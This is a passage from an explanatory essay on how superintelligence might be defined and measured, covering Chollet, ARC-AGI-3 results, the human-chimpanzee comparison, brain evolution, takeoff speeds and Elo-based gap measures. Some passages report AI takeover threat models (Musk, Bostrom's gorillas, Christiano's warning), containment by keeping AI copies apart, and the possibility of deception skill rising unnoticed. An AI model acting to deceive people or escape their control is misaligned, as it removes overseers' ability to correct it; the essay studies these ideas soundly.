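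The choice of tasks is also questionable. Most computable environments have nothing to do with medicine, law or anything else people care about, so a high average over them might be of little use. Genewein and colleagues reply that one can restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. Either change would also make the measure depend on human preferences, which it was meant to avoid. That seems acceptable, since someone who asks whether AI will surpass people usually has human tasks in mind.

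### Skill and the speed of learning

The Legg-Hutter score rewards success, and Legg and Hutter say they don't mind whether it comes from a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He regards skill as the product of intelligence, and intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. A full comparison also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from what the system has already encountered.

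Chollet's reason is that developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people well below champion level to find ways to beat it reliably. The program could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

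Chollet also rejects the idea of an absolute scale. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, so a method is good only relative to some range of problems. The real world doesn't present every possible problem equally often, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a useful general ability. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness is more persuasive. A fit person tends to do well at running, swimming and basketball, but isn't fit for conditions on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest route.

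None of this rules out superintelligence. Chollet sees no reason why human learning efficiency should be the maximum, and he allows that a system might surpass it or learn a broader range of tasks. He insists only that the range be specified. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is just efficient learning but accepts that such learning is one sign of it. For many practical purposes, efficiency matters less than skill. A system that needed 45,000 years of simulated practice to become a superb hacker would be just as dangerous as one that needed a week, as long as its targets didn't change faster than it could retrain.

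Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around his view. The third version puts an AI in simple grid games without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it needs with the number that people need on their first try. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score of a leading model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

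AI has therefore passed typical people at learning these games efficiently as well as at playing them. However, the action count covers only what happens inside the game and leaves out the enormous amount of data in the model's earlier training, which Chollet's definition would include. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also questions whether the ARC series measures general intelligence or only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

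### Many dimensions and strange profiles

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further than Chollet. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. If there were only one scale, he points out, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. Nobody has a measurement that would do this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can, but few would call the squirrel cleverer.

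Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single number, the g-factor. Legg and Hutter note that this is compatible with having many distinct abilities, since someone can have a high g-factor and also an exceptional gift for music. The pattern needn't hold for machines, since a language model can do well on an IQ test without the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in people.

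But the idea of a machine smarter than humans can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction has a clear meaning, and a machine that did everything we do better would refute it. He bases it on the engineering rule that a general-purpose tool can't outperform specialised ones. The rule is sensible when the tools have equal resources, but a data centre can have far more resources than a brain. One AI system can also contain a chess engine, a theorem prover and a protein model, and use whichever it needs.

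*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a more careful case against a single scale. It rejects the view that AI progresses from narrow ability to the human level and then to superintelligence. To combine many abilities into one number, someone has to divide thinking into tasks and decide how much each task counts. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give it a very different score. The paper adds that without a single scale, intelligence itself can't grow exponentially in an intelligence explosion. This is correct, but the argument for an explosion can use quantities that do have units, such as algorithmic efficiency.

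They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman strengths alongside weaknesses that few people have. If so, an odd mistake is poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion is poor evidence that a person lacks it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who also calls AI an alien intelligence, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring how machines think.

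Recent models fit this description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. Part of the weakness came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score about five weeks later, so even a real weakness of this strange kind can disappear quickly.

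Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to have a mix of strengths and weaknesses relative to humans than to become a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI and human minds have different architectures. Different architectures do make different patterns of strength likely, but an AI's abilities could be uneven and still all exceed human level. Rejecting a single scale of intelligence doesn't settle whether AI's weakest abilities will rise above human level, which is an empirical question.

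### Better at everything that matters

Some minds can be compared without a single scale. One system dominates another on a set of tasks if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The Learner dominates the Repeater because it ties in the steady game and wins the other two. It therefore gets the higher score however the games are weighted, as long as each has some weight. We can rank these two without deciding which reference machine is natural or how much each ability should count.

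Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. The Learner doesn't dominate the Alternator, which does better on the slide, and neither a person nor a squirrel dominates the other if the tasks include remembering where acorns are buried. This seems an advantage, because it is often more accurate to say that each is better at some tasks than to rank one above the other.

However, the set of tasks has to be limited. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. For any agent, they can construct an environment in which one of its characteristic moves is rewarded forever and any other move is punished. Even a very intelligent agent would fail in an environment that rewarded only the mistakes of a particular weak one. Dominance is useful only over a list of tasks that matter, such as designing drugs, proving theorems, running companies and persuading voters. People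 have to choose that list, and they can leave out tasks such as finding acorns.

Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence is close to dominance over human tasks. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, which brings back some of the dispute over how to count domains. The definition also requires a margin, since a machine that was only slightly better than the best people at everything would be dominant but would not be "far more intelligent". Each task can have its own measure of the margin, such as time taken, error rate or, for contests, the Elo ratings that chess players use. "Far more intelligent than humans" then means much better by those measures on nearly every task that matters, without any claim that one system has ten times as much intelligence as another.

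On some tasks, a machine cannot do much better than a person. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can beat a careful adult. The fourth premise of the explosion argument, that there is much room above the human level, therefore has to be true of the tasks that matter, and the amount of room may differ greatly between tasks.

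## What the gap between humans and other primates shows

People often describe superintelligence by saying that AI will be to humans what humans are to monkeys. The comparison explains what "far more intelligent" means without having to measure intelligence or specify a margin. A monkey can't do algebra at any speed, can't tell whether someone else has done it correctly, and doesn't know that algebra exists. An AI with that kind of advantage over people would have what Bostrom called quality superintelligence. Most versions of the comparison use chimpanzees, which are apes rather than monkeys and are among our closest living relatives.

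### The village idiot, Einstein and the chimp

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contains the best-known version. It draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the two people close together, and the line continuing far to the right. Yudkowsky writes that the scale seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal socially only with other humans. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

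Yudkowsky gives two reasons for putting the two people side by side. The first is that their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's has at most some minor "engine tweaks". The second is that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. The first reason is incomplete, because chimps have all three parts too. The second is better, since it shows how a difference that seems enormous to humans can be invisible to a less intelligent animal.

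The strongest form of this argument is that everyone we have met has nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences among people are a poor guide to how much better a mind could be. The argument doesn't show that anything could occupy the right-hand side of the line. Yudkowsky filled that side with planet-sized computers and other inventions of science fiction, and admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

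In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Elon Musk used the same comparison to argue that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years. He expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five. If the gap between AI and humans were vastly greater than the one between humans and chimpanzees, he argued, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". (He actually said "between AI and chimpanzees", an evident slip.) In a later interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said he could not see people controlling digital intelligence if it came to a million times the total of biological intelligence.

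A large total amount of thinking doesn't by itself put anyone in the chimp's position. Humanity already does billions of times as much thinking as any one person, yet that person can read humanity's textbooks and correct its mistakes. Musk's conclusion follows from the comparison only if the AI differs from people in something other than how much thinking it does.

The comparison also leaves open what the stronger party would do. Musk told Isaacson that AI might have little interest in ruling people, just as people mostly leave chimps in the forest alone. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said humans had pushed the other primates into small corners of the world, including zoos, and called this one possible outcome for us.

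Bostrom compared people facing a superintelligent machine to gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison illustrates helplessness without establishing which abilities would let a machine make people helpless. Someone who uses it still has to explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an internet forum post, argues that human dominance over chimps is a sample of one. Chimps are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimps don't control the forest. Greater intelligence has brought control over other species only once, so we need to know what was special about the human case.

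### Three times as many neurons

According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives a figure of 6.4 billion for macaque monkeys. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and more than thirteen times as many as macaques.

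However, a raw count of neurons can be misleading. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, and the paper suggests that this may be related to sensing and movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain that is heavily involved in reasoning and planning, has only 5.6 billion neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion, roughly twice as many as that of any other great ape.

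Apart from its size, the human cortex looks much like an ape's. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the two have the same layers and the same proportions of cell types. Humans have more of the repeating units that make up the cortex, and a greater number of distinct cortical areas. The human brain as a whole is remarkable for its number of neurons, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes* reports that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with that many.

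This supports the view that AI can improve a great deal through scale, since evolution seems to have produced a physicist's brain largely by building more of what it already had. But neuron numbers also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies that counted neurons in the human cortex, and in each one the highest count was at least double the lowest. In one study the counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion. Some of the spread may be measurement error, but if even half of it is real, some people differ from each other in neuron count by nearly as much as the average person differs from an ape. Yet nobody thinks their abilities differ as much as a human's and a chimpanzee's. So doubling the number of cortical neurons can't be enough on its own to create a gap in kind.

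### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its container moved, picking the larger of two quantities, or working out from a rattle which cup held the food. Others were social, such as copying a solution someone demonstrated, following a person's gaze, or working out what an experimenter was trying to do.

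According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and the chimps, whose average age was ten, did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did far better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. The children got about three-quarters of the social trials right, and the apes about a third. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on the physical tests too. Herrmann and Tomasello concluded that early in life humans are specialised for learning from other people, and that this lets them acquire everything else.

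Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as the apes. Ravens also did about as well. A chimp has more than four times as many neurons as a macaque, so either the extra neurons do little for these skills or the tests are too easy to reveal what they do. If the tests are too easy, the similar scores of chimps and toddlers are also weaker evidence of similar ability, because an easy test can give the same score to individuals of different ability.

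The social tests have a different weakness, because they required apes to read the intentions of another species. Chimpanzees do better in some other experiments. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimps that direct information towards group members who lack it, and that look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object to be. Part of the difference may also be willingness. *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a review of a book by Tomasello, recounts tests in which an experimenter who seemed incompetent needed help. Children helped enthusiastically, while apes helped only for food. An animal that understands what others are trying to do but has no interest in helping them would not collaborate on research, however intelligent it was.

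### What language and culture add

Given ordinary schooling, a two-year-old will learn to read, multiply and perhaps use calculus, none of which a chimp will ever learn. Yet hardly anyone who uses calculus could have invented it, or even the numerals it is written in. Most of what separates a modern adult from a chimp came from other people.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this in *The Secret of Our Success*. In his account, people learn techniques by copying, improve them slightly and pass them on, and so accumulate methods that no individual could have devised. Intelligent European explorers died because they didn't know how to find or prepare food in places where the local people lived comfortably. Some isolated populations lost the ability to make complex tools such as boats once they became too small to preserve the knowledge.

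David Chapman, a writer on AI quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, adds that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The basic chronology supports him, though he overstates the point somewhat, since people had fire and cooking long before they had farms. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. The brain hardly changed in the period when human power grew most.

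Brains may still be important, since chimpanzees raised among humans have not learned language as children do. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. In the 1970s another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, learned many signs from his trainers but not how to build sentences with them. Raising a child without culture would be monstrous, and the nearest real cases provide little evidence. A girl known as Genie spent most of her first 13 years in isolation and never fully acquired a first language, but her captors also abused her severely, so nobody can separate the effects of missing language from those of the abuse.

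Brains and culture also shaped each other. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested both in zoos, under similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own, which fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others evolve to be cleverer individually. Humans may be an extreme case, in which a small advantage in learning from others made larger brains a net advantage, which in turn made more culture possible.

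An AI system trains on much of the culture that people have written down, so it starts with what took humans longest to acquire. Whether it can go as far beyond that as people went beyond apes depends on what kind of gap we mean.

### Five marks of a gap in kind

The gap between a person and a chimp combines at least five differences, which need not occur together. For a given kind of work, the lesser mind may have any of these limitations:

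1. It can't do the task with any amount of time, like Bostrom's monkey faced with a theorem.
2. It can't check the answer. Checking is often much easier than finding. Hardly anyone could split a 100-digit number into its prime factors by hand, but any patient adult can multiply two proposed factors and see whether the answer is right. A chimp can't do that either.
3. It can't follow an explanation, however good the teacher.
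4. It can't tell greater minds apart, as Yudkowsky's chimp can't tell Einstein from the village idiot.
5. It has nothing to contribute to the work.

All five hold between chimps and people in mathematics, law or engineering, but some don't hold for simpler matters. A chimp that could never build a ladder can see that the ladder reached the fruit, so it can check a result without understanding how anyone produced it. A chimp that knows which of its companions has seen a snake can tell which is better informed. A dog that doesn't know what a crime is can still help a police search by smelling things the officers can't.

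The same marks also separate people from each other, in weaker form. Most adults can't check a research proof in algebraic geometry, and couldn't tell the world's best geometer from the fiftieth best without asking other geometers. They can ask because a chain of people connects them to the experts. A graduate student understands much of what the expert does, a good undergraduate understands the graduate student, and so on. No such chain connects people to chimps. If AI far surpassed humans, it would matter a great deal whether intermediate minds existed that could explain the strongest systems' work, and whether people could trust those minds.

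The marks also have different consequences. If people couldn't check an AI's answers, they would have to rely on its track record or its good intentions. If they could check the answers but had nothing to contribute, they would have no work as researchers but could still reject a bad plan. Saying that AI will be to us as we are to chimps means that all five marks will hold for most important work, which is a much stronger claim than saying that AI will do the work better.

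### Whether the step can happen again

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that a gap like the one between humans and chimps can occur only once. Humans have a symbolic language in which they can state and improve theories, and they build on the inventions of their ancestors. Chimps have neither ability, so Vinding counts each as a step from zero to one. A later mind can have a more accurate physics or a bigger library, but it can't repeat the change from no physics to some physics. In his view, any future advantage will be one of degree.

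Vinding's case is strongest against the third mark, the inability to follow an explanation. He quotes Robin Hanson's response to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people already have several sciences of the mind and can understand much about minds more capable than their own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who considers a computer built around an entire star. People can calculate how much computing it could do, how long messages between two such computers would take, and why the programs inside would compete for resources, while a chimp knows nothing comparable about human politics.

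Still, such general knowledge leaves most of the particulars unexplained. Someone playing against a chess engine knows that it follows the rules, is designed to win and searches through possible moves, but she may have no idea why it just moved its rook. Similarly, we might be able to use physics to work out how much energy a superintelligence could use without knowing what it intended to do next.

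Vinding shows that these two steps can't recur, but doesn't rule out others. Before language existed, no animal could have listed it among the abilities it lacked, and people might be equally unable to name what they are missing. This possibility makes our failure to imagine a further step only weak evidence against one, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, another forum post, turns the same idea into a hypothesis about AI. The evidence that intelligence can vary enormously comes from comparing our achievements with those of animals. If humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and language accounts for the rest of the difference in achievement, that evidence would largely disappear, and AI might produce "geniuses" but not "gods".

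One reply from readers of the post was that language transfers knowledge slowly and incompletely, whereas an AI system can copy itself exactly and perhaps merge what two copies have learned. If passing on knowledge badly gave humans such an advantage over chimps, passing it on almost perfectly could give AI a large advantage over humans. The author accepted that such systems would become very powerful, but argued that a crowd of geniuses is easier to manage than a single overwhelming mind because people can keep the members apart and still use their work, though this works only while people do keep them apart.

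The other reply is that humans are about as stupid as a species can be and still take over the world, because a cleverer ancestor would have done it sooner. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are near the top of the range of possible intelligence, though the timing fits the argument less well than it seems to. If modern brains existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, the final delay was due to culture, climate or population rather than intelligence. A version of the argument still holds, because evolution shaped human brains for foraging and life in small groups, not for physics. It would be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the best possible brains for research.

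### Whether people can understand anything that has an explanation

The physicist David Deutsch offers a more general reason to think that no mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimp's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. He draws an analogy with universal computers, which can all solve the same problems, given enough time and memory, because each can imitate any other. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds that can create explanations. An AI might think faster and remember more, but in his view people can use computers to make up the difference. He thinks that believing in truths that other minds could grasp but people never could, whatever help they had, is little better than appealing to the supernatural.

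If he is right, the first and third marks can't strictly hold between AI and people, because people with unlimited time could do the task and follow the explanation. A chimp with unlimited time could do neither, so the comparison would fail on its strongest points.

The usual reply is that people may be able to understand something in principle but not within a lifetime. A person reading one step per second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to get through an explanation with a trillion steps. Working memory is another limit, because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Pencil and paper let them store more, but they still take in only a few items at a time from the page, so they may read every step of an explanation without understanding the whole.

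A defender of Deutsch can answer that people rarely need every step. No individual understands every part of an airliner, but engineers understand it together by dividing it into parts and summarising each part for the others. Many explanations that look impossibly long will also shrink once someone finds the right concepts, as has often happened in science. A bright teenager can now learn in an afternoon what took Newton years. But some important truths may have no short summary, because they depend on thousands of interacting details that can't be divided among specialists.

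Universality in computing doesn't automatically carry over to explanation, because carrying out a program's steps is different from understanding them. As the philosopher John Searle pointed out in a thought experiment, a person with enough paper could carry out by hand every instruction in a program that translates Chinese and still not understand Chinese. Deutsch therefore has to add that explanation is all-or-nothing too. Differences among people make that harder to believe, since some never manage to learn calculus despite years of trying. He would put this down to lack of interest or bad teaching, but unless that is true in every case, he has to draw a line between people who are universal explainers and people who aren't.

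The dispute matters less in practice than in philosophy. If people needed 400 years of study to understand an AI's design for a new power grid, they would have to decide long before then whether to build it. They would be in much the same position as a mind that could never understand the design. Deutsch's argument gives them a reason to ask the AI for a shorter explanation, and some hope that one exists.

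### Small changes and sudden jumps

The history of primates also bears on how quickly AI might surpass humans. On Yudkowsky's line, the distance from village idiot to Einstein is tiny. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, people sometimes infer from this that AI developers will need little effort to cross it, so AI will seem to race past us.

Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. The best possible machine, he reports, might reach about 3,600. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers took over four decades, from the 1950s to 1997, to get from beginner to champion level, with a millionfold increase in computing power. Chess is an unusual case because it has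 a perfect way to play, and Elo points measure how often one player beats another rather than how much more intelligent the winner is. Even so, computers took much longer to cross the human range than its tiny stretch on Yudkowsky's line would suggest.

Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the range of human intelligence. He added that the crossing still took only about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. His point about how much room there is above Einstein still holds, because the width of the human range doesn't limit what is beyond it.

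Comparing human and chimpanzee brains provides a second argument for sudden jumps. The two lines separated about six million years ago, a short time in evolution, and the changes since then look modest. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes laboratory-grown brain tissue in which one stage of division in the cells that produce neurons lasts nearly five hours longer in humans than in chimpanzees. Small changes in how genes regulate growth before birth may account for much of the difference in brain size. If such changes explain the difference between fishing for termites and landing on the Moon, a small change to an AI system might also produce an enormous leap in ability, perhaps without warning.

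Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered this in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing, which required only a slight talent for science, technology or accumulating culture. Easy improvements to these abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years, and when they finally occurred, progress in technology looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every step. They are likely to make easy improvements as soon as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than human power did.

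This account convincingly explains why the chimp case is a poor model for AI, but it applies only to abilities that developers are working on. An ability that nobody measures or rewards could still improve suddenly as a side effect, just as the ability to do science did in a brain that evolution had shaped for other purposes. Skill at deceiving people might improve this way, but skill at AI research is unlikely to, because companies are deliberately trying to increase it.

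Christiano's old reply to the chimp argument is still a reason to expect steep but continuous progress rather than a sudden jump, though not a reason to expect that progress to take long. His essay became a standard statement of the case for a "slow" takeoff, by which he meant that the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause.

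## How a gap between AI and people can be assessed

People can fall behind a machine in two ways. The machine may do a task better than they can, or it may do the task in a way they can't check or follow, as a chimpanzee can't follow algebra. Methods for measuring the first kind of gap are most developed in chess, because engines have been stronger than the best players for more than twenty years. The second kind is harder to test, but chess and recent mathematics provide some evidence.

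### Win rates

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. The expected score between two players depends only on the difference between their ratings. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and a player rated 400 higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Every further 400 rating points multiplies this ratio by ten, so a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, and a lead of D means 10<sup>D/400</sup> to one.

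| Rating lead | Odds | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 200 | about 3 to 1 | 76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 |

The strongest chess engines are rated around 3,600 or a little higher on engine rating lists, and the best human players are in the 2,800s, a gap of roughly 800 rating points. With that gap, the engine should score about 100 points in a 101-game match and the human about one, perhaps from two draws.

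This figure is calculated from a chain of comparisons, not observed in a match of that length. If A beats B at ten to one and B beats C at ten to one, the formula predicts that A beats C at a hundred to one. Chaining can therefore measure gaps too wide to observe directly. But engines are rated mainly on games against other engines, and people on games against other people. Few games connect the two lists, so the 800-point gap is only approximate.

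The formula also assumes that a player's strength is the same against every opponent. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against a program that was far better than any professional. Another program had searched for weaknesses in its play and found that it failed to detect when an opponent was slowly encircling its stones. A system with a high rating usually wins, but a much weaker opponent who knows its weakness may still beat it.

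Outside games, someone has to judge which side did better. Public leaderboards rate chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and converting the votes into Elo-style scores. This works while the voters can tell which answer is better. If they can't, the votes measure only which one sounds better. In chess, the rules determine the winner, so someone who understands neither engine's play can still count wins. Over a long match, even a 75-point Elo lead is clear, because the stronger engine scores about 61 points per 100 games.

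### Starting a piece down

Win rates become uninformative once one side wins nearly every game, because odds of a thousand to one and ten thousand to one both look like an unbroken run of losses for the weaker side. A handicap makes the contest close again. In chess, the stronger side can start without a pawn or a knight, and the handicap that produces an even match measures the gap.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started every game without a knight. Without that handicap, he would probably have lost every game. Versions of another engine, Leela, that were trained to play a piece down have since beaten grandmasters in fast games.

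The difference lies partly in what the engines assume about their opponents. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) explains that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, while people often choose a slightly worse move that will confuse a human opponent. A perfect opponent who is a knight ahead will win whatever the engine plays, so an engine that assumes perfect play has little reason to prefer a move that sets a trap. Handicap matches therefore measure skill at exploiting mistakes as well as skill at finding the best move. Outside chess, exploiting mistakes may matter more, since a company or an army never faces a perfect opponent.

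A handicap also shows how far other advantages can make up for lesser ability. A grandmaster with an extra queen will beat any engine. Similarly, an AI that runs a company better than any person might still lose to a rival with fifty times its budget. Researchers could test this by giving an AI less money, time or compute than the people it competes with.

No handicap, not even three extra queens, would help a chimp at chess, because it doesn't know that there is a game. By this test, the gap between grandmasters and engines is large but different in kind from the gap between people and chimps.

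### Experts and years

For most work, a more natural measure is how many people it would take to do the same thing, and how long they would need. Genewein and colleagues use this measure to set the threshold for superintelligence at 20,000 experts working for ten years. They also give a smaller example, in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If an engineer can convert and test 500 lines a day, the job would take one person 1,000 working days, or more than four years. At 100 lines a day, it would take about twenty years. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace, but it has a clear meaning because a team can divide this kind of work.

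Many tasks don't divide so easily. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Another 50,000 voters of the same strength would hardly have changed the result, so perhaps no number of average players is equivalent to one Kasparov.

Discoveries are even harder to convert into years of work. The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis in the late 2000s, and an AI system proved it in 2026, on the third day of its run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have proved it "with some more years". But comparing those years with the AI system's three days leaves out the human work the proof builds on, some of it decades old.

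Experts' estimates of the remaining work can also be badly wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem was still beyond AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. A claim that AI did "fifty years of work" on an open problem therefore deserves little weight, since even someone as knowledgeable as Tao can misjudge the distance to a solution by decades.

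### What people still add

Another test is whether people improve the machine's results. If a grandmaster working with an engine beats the same engine playing alone, the grandmaster is contributing something the engine lacks. People clearly contributed in 2005, when two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Engines have since gained hundreds of rating points, and a grandmaster's corrections now usually make their play worse.

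In principle, the team should never do worse than its engine, because the person can accept every move the engine recommends. Teams do worse when people can't tell their good objections from their bad ones. A grandmaster might have a useful idea once in a hundred moves, but if she can't recognise it, she will lose more from the other 99 than she gains. An added-value test therefore measures both whether people have anything to contribute and whether they know when they are right.

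Chess is no longer a very sensitive test of whether a person can improve on an engine's play. Correspondence players are allowed to use engines, and at the highest level almost all their games end in draws. A player who improved slightly on the engine's moves would rarely turn one of those draws into a win.

In mathematics, people's contributions to AI results range from substantial to almost nothing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasted the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis with the more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Even Alpöge's contribution seems to have shrunk over the project. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett,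 2026). Whether Claude could have finished without him is unknown. Finding out would require running the same model on the same problem with equal compute and no mathematician. Repeating this comparison on many problems each year would show whether expert guidance is losing its value.

### The choice of units

Ord warns that the same progress can look very different on different scales. In the model behind Elo ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, adjusted to resemble an older rating system.

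Suppose an engine gains 40 Elo points every year, so its rating is 400 points higher after ten years. Its odds against an opponent who never improves grow by about 26% a year and are ten times as high after ten years. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Ord points out that there is often little discussion of which scale is more natural, and that there may be no correct answer. A claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

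Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI that gets 90% of tasks right fails once in ten tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. At 100% it never fails, so the average time between failures is infinite. A graph of that time would rise without limit as accuracy rose the last small amount to 100%.

Ord compares this to a problem in black hole physics. An early mathematical description gave an infinite value at a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. Similarly, a system that never fails on one set of tasks isn't infinitely intelligent. It may be useless at everything else, and another system could do much harder tasks with less compute. Ord adds that time horizons, which measure the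 length of the tasks an AI can complete, share some of this weakness.

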